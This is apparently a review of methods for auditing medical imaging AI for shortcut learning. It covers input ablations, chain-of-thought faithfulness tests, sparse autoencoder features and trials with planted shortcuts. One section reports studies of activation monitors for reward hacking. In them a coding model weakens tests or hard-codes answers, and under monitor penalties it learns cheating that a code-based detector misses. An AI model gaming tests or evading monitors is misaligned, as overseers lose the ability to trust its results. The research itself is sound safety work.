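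A model that receives a written report may be almost as accurate without the image. *ModaLens* (2026) measured the accuracy of one such model with each input removed. The model scored 93.1% with both, 91.3% without the image and 77.3% without the report. Always answering yes would have scored 84.6%. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the yes cases and the no cases, so a constant answer scores 50%, was 92.7% with the report alone and 47.9% with the image alone. A doctor who asked this model for a second opinion on the image would therefore get an answer based mostly on the report.

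### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, known as a **chain of thought**. If those steps accurately reflected how the model reached its answer, an auditor could read them and look for the drain. Researchers call reasoning of this kind faithful, and the usual test inserts a cue on purpose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version:

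1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the professor's option.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers and its influence appears in the written reasoning for 10 of them, the score is 25%. The reasoning for the other 30 omits that influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this failure as information travelling from the prompt to the answer without passing through the written reasoning, which may stay nearly the same while the answer changes.

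The Stanford professor paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be true, since a summary can leave things out without being wrong, but an auditor still won't find a shortcut by reading an explanation that omits it.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adapts the test to medicine. Its cues look like ordinary clinical context, such as a colleague's opinion, a patient's belief, local practice or how common a disease is. The judge has to decide whether the model relied on the cue or instead rejected it, never mentioned it or used it only to check an answer it had already reached. But medical cues make the results harder to interpret. A doctor should consider how common a disease is, so a model that changes its answer for that reason isn't necessarily gaming the task.

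Another test interrupts the reasoning partway and has the model answer immediately. If that answer matches the final one, the later steps probably did little to produce it. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, instead tracks which diagnosis the model has already written and whether it keeps that diagnosis as it continues. This is easier to do with saved records, but it covers only what the model wrote, and the model may have reached the diagnosis earlier.

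Removing cues has produced some of the more useful medical results. Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each model's original explanation had used the mark. Some models often mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy without them, while others depended on them more. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by about 3.6 points, and among its answers whose explanations used a mark, 14.3% went from right to wrong when the mark was erased. A written explanation can therefore mislead by leaving out a cue that decided the answer or by citing one that made little difference.

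The missing-image experiments give even stronger reason to doubt a model's written explanations. Asadi and colleagues' small text-only model could not receive images, yet its explanations of chest X-rays were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A sentence about a visible lung edge is therefore not evidence that the model detected one. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4V gave flawed explanations for more than a third of its correct answers to clinical image questions, most often because it had misread the image. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so evidence from models' written reasoning may be getting weaker.

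### Features in a model that writes reports

An auditor who doesn't trust the model's written reasons can examine its activations. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) did this for MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of the model's language network. The autoencoder represents activations using only a few of those features at a time.

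GPT-4o described the features and tested its descriptions on new examples, much as MedGemma did for MedCLIP. Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. A feature for descriptions of chest tube placement or removal was among the best, at 0.96. The model therefore encodes something about chest tubes, and the autoencoder isolated it without any chest tube labels.

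It is less clear that this feature responds to a tube in the image. MAIRA-2 can also read the patient's previous report, and GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from text alone. The feature might respond to the words "chest tube" in the previous report. If so, it could point to a different shortcut, in which the model copies an old finding instead of reading the new image.

The next step is to turn the feature up or down and see whether the reported diagnosis changes. Bouzid and colleagues tried this with a range of features, adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations at every word. The best feature produced the intended change and nothing else in only 11.3% of reports. About 35% of reports did not change, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For example, strengthening a feature about notifying doctors by telephone added a pneumothorax to a report that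 had originally ruled one out.

This makes steering a poor test of reliance for now. If an auditor turned down the chest tube feature and a pneumothorax disappeared from the report, the model might have relied on the tube, or the report might have changed for an unrelated reason. Bouzid and colleagues did not look for shortcuts, so their study doesn't show whether MAIRA-2 uses chest tubes to diagnose a pneumothorax.

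### A feature that responds to how the question is worded

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) came closer to tracing an unwanted influence inside a medical model. They rephrased chest X-ray questions without changing the meaning and counted how often a model's answer flipped between yes and no. The flip rate ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models.

A low flip rate can be a bad sign, because a model that doesn't use the film has one less thing that could change its answers. On one set of questions, MedGemma-27B flipped on 9.4% and the smaller MedGemma-4B on 18.2%. But when the researchers replaced the film with a blank grey image, the larger model gave the same answer to 85% of the questions, compared with 66% for the smaller one.

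To find out what caused the flips, the researchers collected 158 clear cases from MedGemma-4B and compared its sparse autoencoder features before and after the questions were reworded. Feature 3818, in the 17th of 34 layers, often changed the most. It was strongly active for formal questions and weakly active for casual ones. Its activation was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it was not just detecting the word "evidence". When it was active, the model was more likely to answer no.

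The researchers then removed the feature's contribution to the change:

x_patched = x_para − Δf × d

Here x_para is the list of activations for the reworded question, Δf is how much the feature changed between the two wordings, and d is the feature's direction. On average, this undid 45% of the shift in the model's preference for yes over no. It fully reversed the flip in only 23 of the 158 cases because a partial correction can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if rewording moves the preference from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), undoing 45% of the move brings it back to +0.1, which is still a yes.

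They also tried setting the feature to zero for every question, and compared this with rewriting every question into one standard form:

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Standard wording | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Setting random features to zero had no effect, and the model became slightly more responsive to swapped images. This is decent evidence that the feature helps cause the flips, though it is only one of several causes. The paper's baseline flip rates for the same model vary considerably between experiments, so comparisons within an experiment are safer. Standard wording achieved about two-thirds of the reduction without access to the model's internals, so a hospital that wanted steadier answers could start with that.

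Sadanandan and Behzadan could produce thousands of pairs of questions with the same meaning but different wording, so they knew which answers had changed for a bad reason before they examined the model's internals. Auditors of image shortcuts usually lack this advantage, because it is harder to produce pairs of X-rays that differ only in whether a chest drain is present.

### Monitors that detect reward hacking as it happens

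Outside medicine, researchers have built monitors that read a language model's activations while it writes and estimate whether it is reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way its designers did not intend. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three language models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a linear classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart. The monitor averages the classifier's scores over the words of a response and the model's last four layers, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 0.5.

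The researchers tested it on new versions trained on mixtures of 5–90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o's verdicts on the responses as the reference. F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The researchers don't report a false-alarm rate, and it can't be calculated from F1 alone.

The monitor could also rely on a shortcut, because it learned to identify which version of a model had written a response, not whether the response was a hack. If the hacking version also wrote shorter answers or had a different tone, the monitor could use those differences. Its scores rose gradually as the share of hacking examples increased, which is consistent with it detecting either hacking or these other differences.

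*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by labelling individual attempts. The model studied, Qwen3-8B, wrote programs and ran tests on them, and it could cheat by weakening the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. GPT-5.4 judged most of the 173,561 attempts, and a fixed rule labelled the rest. The activation monitor scores every word the model writes and averages the eight highest scores, so that a brief moment of cheating can still raise the score of a long answer. A combined version also uses other summaries of the activations, along with features of the finished files.

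The combined monitor caught 99% of the shortcuts at a false-alarm rate of 1% on programming problems that were not in its training data. Its AUC was 0.997 when comparing attempts at the same problem. The activation monitor alone reached 0.987, and a simple classifier that used only the finished files reached 0.985, so activations improved an already good result.

Most of those attempts came from prompts that told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. When Jiang and colleagues removed that encouragement and locked the tests, the model took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 attempts. With its threshold unchanged, the activation monitor caught 73% of those shortcuts and flagged 0.1% of the honest attempts. When the model could still edit the tests, the monitor caught 82% of shortcuts and flagged 3% of honest attempts. False alarms matter most when the problem is rare. If one radiology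 report in 1,000 depended on a shortcut, a monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten false alarms for every shortcut it caught.

Jiang and colleagues also penalised the model during training whenever their monitor flagged likely cheating. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor still detected cheating. However, the model learned to cheat in ways that a detector based only on the words in the code missed, and that detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

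Neither team tested its monitor on a clinical task, and adapting one would be difficult. Jiang and colleagues could label their examples because a judge can find a weakened test in the files. But when a model infers a pneumothorax from a chest drain, its report may read exactly like one from a model that found the lung edge. To train a monitor, researchers would first have to identify which reports depended on the drain, for instance by editing the drain out of each film and checking whether the report changed.

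## Trials with planted shortcuts: how often the tools succeed

If a heat map highlights a chest drain in an X-ray from a real hospital, the auditor can't check whether the map is right, because nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. Researchers therefore test tools with a **planted shortcut**, a cue that they add to the training images. They might put a text tag on every image in one class, train a model, and confirm that it relies on the tag by adding the tag to other images and checking that the answers change. Then they apply the tool and see whether it reveals the tag. They also need to test it on a clean model that ignores the tag, because a tool that highlights tags in every model can't help an auditor identify which models rely on them.

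The results depend heavily on whether the auditor knows what to look for. An auditor who already suspects that the model relies on tags can select tagged images and check the corner where the tag appears, or add a tag to an image and run the model again. If the shortcut is unknown, the auditor has to work out which cue matters from only the model and some images.

### Three tasks and three cues

The best-known trial to separate these two situations is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models judged bone age from hand radiographs, in five stages from infancy to after puberty, graded arthritis in knee radiographs from 0 to 4, and distinguished ten breeds of dog. There were 12,282 hands and 5,778 knees for training. The researchers planted one of three cues at a time:

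- a hospital tag reading "MGH"
- a pair of vertical stripes
- a blur over the background.

Each cue appeared with only one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. To check that a model relied on the cue, the researchers took images without it that the model had put in some other class, added the cue, and counted how many the model moved to the cue's class. This gives the **spurious score**:

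P( f(x with cue) = cue's class | f(x) ≠ cue's class )

If tagging 100 hands from other age groups makes the model classify 90 of them as pre-pubertal, the score is 0.9. A model counted as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

These thresholds reliably establish which models use the shortcut, but they exclude models with intermediate reliance on it. The pneumothorax network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had learned something about lungs and probably something about drains. A model like that might be harder to detect than one whose output follows a tag 85% of the time.

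### Maps that highlight the tag in clean models too

The trial covered four kinds of attribution map: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look, on which identical images score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used it in three measures:

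- The **known-shortcut measure** compares a shortcut model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The **cause-for-concern measure** compares the maps that a shortcut model and a clean model give for an image without the cue. It stands for the auditor who doesn't know about the cue, and a high score is bad, because the shortcut model's map looks normal.
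- The **false-alarm measure** compares the two models' maps for an image with the cue. A high score is bad, because the clean model appears to rely on the cue as well.

Each cell below gives the scores for hands, knees and dogs, in that order, averaged over five models with different random starting weights.

| Cue and method | Known shortcut | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradients | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 |
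| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 |
| Tag, integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 |
| Tag, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 |
| Blur, gradients | 0.21, 0.13, 0.29 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.55 |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.38, 0.56 |
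| Blur, integrated gradients | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.35 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.47 |
| Blur, Guided Backpropagation | 0.13, 0.31, 0.35 | 0.64, 0.67, 0.71 | 0.51, 0.58, 0.73 |

The maps found the tag reasonably well when the researchers knew it was there. Results were similar for the stripes but poor for the blur. The scoring may partly explain the poor results, since a blurred background fills much of the picture and gradient maps tend to highlight scattered points.

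A more serious problem is that a clean model's map can resemble the ideal map of the tag as closely as a shortcut model's map does. A variant of the false-alarm measure scores this resemblance. With plain gradients, the shortcut models scored 0.65 and the clean models 0.56 on hands, but on dogs the clean models scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. Across all four methods and three tasks, the shortcut models' advantage ranged from −0.05 to 0.21. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore learns little about whether the model uses it.

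### Different maps, but no warning

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut, although their cause-for-concern scores for the tag seem to contradict the paper's title. The scores for every method except Guided Backpropagation run from 0.32 to 0.42, mostly weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The shortcut model and the clean model produce different maps of an untagged hand, which seems to be what an auditor needs.

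One of their reasons is that the false-alarm scores are mostly higher than the cause-for-concern scores, so the methods seem more likely to raise a false alarm than a true one. This argument is loose because both scores measure how similar two pictures look, not how often anyone would raise an alarm.

Their description of how people use these maps supports the conclusion better. An auditor has only one model, with no clean one to compare it with, and would have to notice something wrong from a single map of an untagged hand. That map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture, just as the toy pneumothorax model's map of the untreated patient couldn't mark the missing drain. The measure also doesn't compare two clean models, whose maps might differ just as much. So a high score is good evidence against a method, as with Guided Backpropagation, but a low score is not evidence that the method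 works.

**TCAV** gave clearer results. A radiologist marked the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones that doctors use to judge bone age, and the researchers computed TCAV scores for those concepts and for the planted cues. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those cues specifically, but it did not detect reliance on the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the maps. On the anatomical concepts alone, the scores of shortcut and clean models did not differ significantly. An auditor who didn't think to test for the tag would therefore have had no warning, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the scores were the same. The researchers also tried a version that divides images into segments and treats each one as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the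 blur.

**Training-point ranking** finds the training images that most affected the model's answer for one test image. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the error on test image x_t would change if training image xᵢ counted slightly more:

I(x_t, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

Here ℓ is the error on an image, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. For a tagged test image, more tagged training images ranked at the top in the shortcut models. This helps an auditor only if they pick a tagged test image and then notice what the top-ranked training images have in common.

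A common quality check for these rankings could be misleading. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the test image's class. The shortcut models scored higher on it than the clean ones, presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Similarity scores can't settle what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

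| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the shortcut models. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group's median rating fell below the midpoint. The paper calls the methods ineffective on this basis, which is slightly harsh. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the shortcut models a point lower than the clean ones, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. These explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the models.

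The participants were not clinicians and were judging dog breeds, so the study doesn't show whether radiologists would judge the maps better or worse. A radiologist knows which parts of a hand matter for bone age and might question a map that a layperson would accept, but might also find it easier to think of an innocent explanation for a strange one.

### Better results on chest X-rays

A year later, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert films. The planted cues imitated real faults: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those caused by dirt in the machine's light path, and a slanting strip that hid the bottom of the image. They added each cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training films and to the same share of positive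 test films. The AUC rose with the share, reaching nearly 1 at 100%, so the worst models would have had the highest scores in ordinary testing.

They tested five post hoc methods on a standard ResNet50:

- Guided Backpropagation
- Grad-CAM
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one image
- a form of SHAP that scores whole patches of the image instead of single pixels
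- Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images.

The sixth method was **Attri-Net**, a classifier with built-in explanations that the same group had introduced in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023). For each disease, a generator trained to produce counterfactuals creates an attribution map, and a logistic regression makes the diagnosis from that map alone, so the map is part of the calculation. But the map doesn't show how the generator produced it, and in principle it could carry faint information that a reader overlooks, as the scores in a concept bottleneck can.

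The main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels that fall within the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. The measure suits small cues, because a cue that covers a fifth of the image can't score above 0.5. A second measure checks whether the explanation changes when the cue is added or removed.

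SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to ideal behaviour. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines, which only Attri-Net's maps showed in a readable form. Guided Backpropagation was about equally sensitive to the planted cue whether or not the training data had contained it. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty models, which is generous to SHAP, since it struggled with one of the three cues.

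They scored only images whose diagnosis flipped when they added or removed the cue, up to 100 per test. This was a sensible way to ensure that there was an effect to find, but an auditor has no list of such images. This selection also prevents the trial from measuring false alarms. If adding a tag flips a clean model's answer for a film, the tag did affect that answer, so a map that highlights the tag is correct. A fair test would use tagged films on which the tag makes no difference, which this selection excludes.

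A result in the follow-up paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), bears more directly on unknown shortcuts. The researchers planted a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1" on films showing an enlarged heart. Attri-Net also produces a summary image for each disease, and the text was clearly legible in the one for enlarged hearts. A reader could have noticed it there without suspecting tags or choosing a tagged film. Fainter traces of the text appeared in the summary image for edema, and the researchers attribute this to the two conditions tending to occur together.

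A printed tag is about the easiest cue to recognise in a summary like this. A chest drain lies in a different position in every patient, so a summary would probably blur it. A hospital would also have to choose Attri-Net from the start, because Attri-Net can't explain another model the hospital already uses.

### A classifier that reads the explanations

People may miss a shortcut in an explanation even when the information is there, so Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The Explainer Divergence Score is the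 classifier's accuracy, and a score of 50% means it did no better than guessing.

The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of model, a perfect classifier's average error, in bits, would be

1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if shortcut and clean models produce the same range of explanations, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the classifiers weren't good enough for a dependable estimate, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

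The images came from two collections of computer-drawn shapes, one flat (dSprites) and one three-dimensional (3dshapes):

| Explanation | Flat: square, stripe, noise | 3D: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients maps | 79.9%, 83.1%, 71.7% | 100%, 99.6%, 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7%, 88.1%, 79.5% | 67.5%, 86.7%, 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5%, 70.7%, 74.4% | 59.5%, 72.0%, 56.9% |

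Every score is above 50%. The heat maps for the 3D shapes identified the model at least 98% of the time, even for images that lacked the cue and came from classes never paired with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person. Training on a shortcut had apparently changed how the network handled unrelated images too.

They also found a weakness in the cause-for-concern measure when they tested it on artificial heat maps that were ideal, noisy or completely random. The classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 70% to 51%, as it should, but the cause-for-concern scores barely changed (0.991, 0.993 and 0.996). In the 2022 trial by Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, two images of pure noise had a similarity close to zero. The two groups presumably scaled their images differently, so "weak" similarity in one study may not be weak in another.

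An auditor can use the information in an explanation only if there is a way to extract it. The researchers trained each classifier on 140 models whose status they knew, and half of those models relied on the same cue that was used in the test. A hospital has one model and no such collection. Before this method could become a practical tool, someone would have to show that a classifier trained on planted squares and stripes also recognises models that rely on a cue absent from its training data.

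### Why the trials disagree

| | Adebayo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Cardozo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | hands, knees, dogs | chest films | drawn shapes |
| Cue present in the images examined | in some tests | always | in some tests |
| Who or what judged the explanations | similarity scores and 200 people | overlap with the cue's known position | a classifier trained on labelled examples |
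| Strongest method | TCAV, for a cue the user names | SHAP and Attri-Net | heat maps or influential images, depending on the shapes |

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Sun and colleagues tested whether a map marks a cue that is in the image, affects the answer and has a known position. Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps pick up visible cues under nearly the same conditions. Their pessimism comes from tests in which the cue was missing from the image or the reader had not been warned about it, which Sun and colleagues' chest X-ray study did not include.

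The results also depend on which methods were tested. Both studies tried only one method in common, Guided Backpropagation, and both found that it marks the cue in clean models. SHAP and Attri-Net did well in the one trial that included them, so the negative results from 2022 don't apply to them directly. Sun and colleagues did not test human readers, so there is no evidence here that a radiologist shown a SHAP map would spot a shortcut.

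### What newer trials add

The most damaging recent evidence concerns false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. In another it appeared on half of each, so it predicted nothing, and in a third it never appeared. The AUC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows they relied on it.

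The researchers then made attribution maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, two forms of LRP and two other methods. With the watermark present, its area received about twice the average importance for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark had been a useful or useless cue in training explained only 2–3% of the variation in importance. A simple edge-detection filter also picked out the watermark.

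In a further test, the researchers reversed the numbers that represent light and dark, which left the picture unchanged. With Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, the watermark then lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it.

Clark and colleagues used one type of network, default settings and no medical images. Also, a map that highlights a watermark isn't always wrong, even when the network has no shortcut. A network trained on many watermarked pictures of dogs may have to recognise the watermark in order to discount it. The map would then correctly show that the network uses the watermark, though not as a sign of "dog".

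The results also don't rule out the kind of SHAP that worked on chest films, which scores patches and differs from Gradient SHAP. But they do mean that highlighting a planted tag is weak evidence for a tool unless the trial also includes models that ignore the tag. Even then, a tool may reasonably give some importance to an unfamiliar cue. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), an explanation method located coughs planted in speech recordings with an AUC of 0.92, but it also gave a cough some importance in a model trained on the original recordings. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that this model's training data contained very few coughs.

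In a well-designed test, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, checked concept methods for false alarms on skin-cancer images. They added an artefact resembling the edge of a microscope's view to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas, and trained a network on each version. They then audited the network trained without the artefact, using images in which the artefact predicted melanoma increasingly well. A linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact, although the network could not have learned to rely on it. Concept directions also gave false alarms.

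The mistake arises because a probe can predict the artefact in the audit images by detecting melanoma. ICON, the paper's proposed method, divides the variation in a layer's activations among the diagnosis and all the listed concepts at once, and assigns any shared part to whichever contributes most. It assigned the artefact less than 1% of the variation in the clean network's last two layers. In the networks trained with the artefact, the artefact's share of the final output rose to as much as 43%, in line with how much those networks actually relied on it.

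The same rule could hide a true shortcut when the cue and the disease almost always occur together in the audit images, because it might attribute their shared effect entirely to the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues' test of rising reliance avoided this problem because only 10% of the melanomas in their audit images had the artefact. An auditor must also list and label the concepts. ICON reports how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder could point to an unknown shortcut, but it could equally reflect real signs of disease that nobody listed.

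Unknown shortcuts have received less attention, but there has been some progress. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch and misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not show the reason, because the patch was missing from the misclassified picture. The researchers instead traced the mistake back to training images, and maps of those images highlighted the patch. This method starts from an error, as an auditor of a real model could, and nobody has to choose an image containing the cue. It could work well for untreated pneumothoraces that a model misses, provided the auditor has the training films.

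The closest thing to a full trial of unknown shortcuts used sound recordings. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method looks for concepts that recur across explanations. It described three of the four shortcuts clearly, but described the fourth, wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. Like the language model that picked out drain features in the CheXpert experiment by Fel and colleagues, it gives a description that a person can check. However, three successes in four cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to almost 100%.

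The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* clustered attribution maps, the approach behind SpRAy, to sort images into groups with and without a planted cue. The method worked poorly when the features were complex and when very few images went against the shortcut. Medical data often have both problems.

### How many alarms would be right

None of these trials gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for a tool used on clinical models, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models, of which 20 rely on a shortcut. The tool flags 70% of those 20 and 40% of the other 80:

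| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a shortcut | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Does not | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Only 14 of the 46 flags (30%) are correct. Before using the tool, the auditor would have given each model a 20% chance of relying on a shortcut. A flag raises that chance to 30%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 11%.

Catching more shortcut models would not help much on its own. If the tool caught all 20 but still flagged 40% of the other models, 20 of its 52 flags would be correct, or 38%. If it still caught only 14 but flagged just 5% of the others, 14 of its 18 flags would be correct, or 78%. A trial that reports only how well a tool highlights planted cues therefore omits the false-positive rate, which matters most here.

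The auditor could check each flag by editing the suspected cue and rerunning the model, if the tool shows which cue to edit. That would rule out most of the 32 false alarms, but it would not find the six shortcut models that the tool failed to flag.

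## What an audit of a clinical system can establish today

To check a flag by editing images, an auditor only needs to submit the edited images and see the model's answers. Other tests require the model's weights or training data, which companies often treat as trade secrets, or permission to retrain the model. How much an audit can establish therefore depends partly on what the developer will share.

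### What each level of access allows

Each row of this table assumes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Methods it adds | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | accuracy by subgroup, image edits and swaps, SHAP on image patches, G-AUDIT on the hospital's own data | whether the model relies on a cue the auditor already suspects |
| Model weights | gradient maps, Grad-CAM, SpRAy, probes, TCAV, sparse autoencoders | which cues the model encodes, including some that nobody suspected |
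| Training data | G-AUDIT on the training data, training-point ranking, OSCAR's reference models | whether the model had a shortcut to learn, and from which images |
| Right to retrain | shortcut testing, penalties on a concept direction | whether the model behaves better when it encodes or uses the cue less |

The most direct tests of whether a model relies on a shortcut need only its outputs. A hospital can compare accuracy for patients with and without drains, or paste an image of a drain into a radiograph and see whether the answer changes. The subgroup comparison needs many patients. If a hospital has 40 untreated pneumothoraces, as in the constructed set of 1,000 radiographs, and the model finds 20 of them, the 95% interval for the true detection rate is about 35% to 65%.

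Researchers in medical imaging also check how a model's outputs correlate with clinical variables, which *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) calls standard practice. These correlations are hard to interpret when the data contain a shortcut. In the constructed set, even a model that diagnosed perfectly would give answers that correlate with drains at 0.75, because the disease itself does. The auditor therefore has to hold the diagnosis fixed, for example by checking whether, among patients without a pneumothorax, those with a drain get higher scores than those without one.

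Researchers without access to a model's internals have exposed at least one serious fault in a widely used product. *Machine learning in medicine* (Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman, 2021) describes how Obermeyer and colleagues found that a proprietary insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, was biased against Black patients. The researchers couldn't see how the algorithm worked, but they had large, detailed datasets. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) explains that the algorithm's designers had used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need, and Black patients had historically received less care.

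Yoon and colleagues think that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the investigation much easier. In this case, though, the most useful inside information would have been what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which one line of documentation could have stated.

Access to a model's weights mainly helps an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular shortcut, because methods such as the clustering used by Pahde and colleagues can suggest one. The auditor can then use edited images to test whether the model relies on it.

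Someone who is allowed to retrain a model can try to repair it. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician identified chest drains as a possible shortcut for pneumothorax and asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to make a model depend on them less. On the internal test films, the partial correlation between pneumothorax and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. But this correlation can also fall because a model has got worse, since random answers don't correlate with anything, so an auditor would also need the accuracy for patients without drains.

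A hospital that buys a clinical AI product usually gets only its outputs, sometimes with a heat map. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that some clinical practices already use heat maps for quality assurance when AI reads chest X-rays. It also describes a study in which heat-map tools consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease. If a map misses the lung edge, the hospital can't tell whether the error is in the model or the map.

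Regulators work largely from documents that the developer supplies, though they can ask for more. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on the documentation developers should submit when they apply to market an AI-enabled device.

### How rarely researchers test for shortcuts

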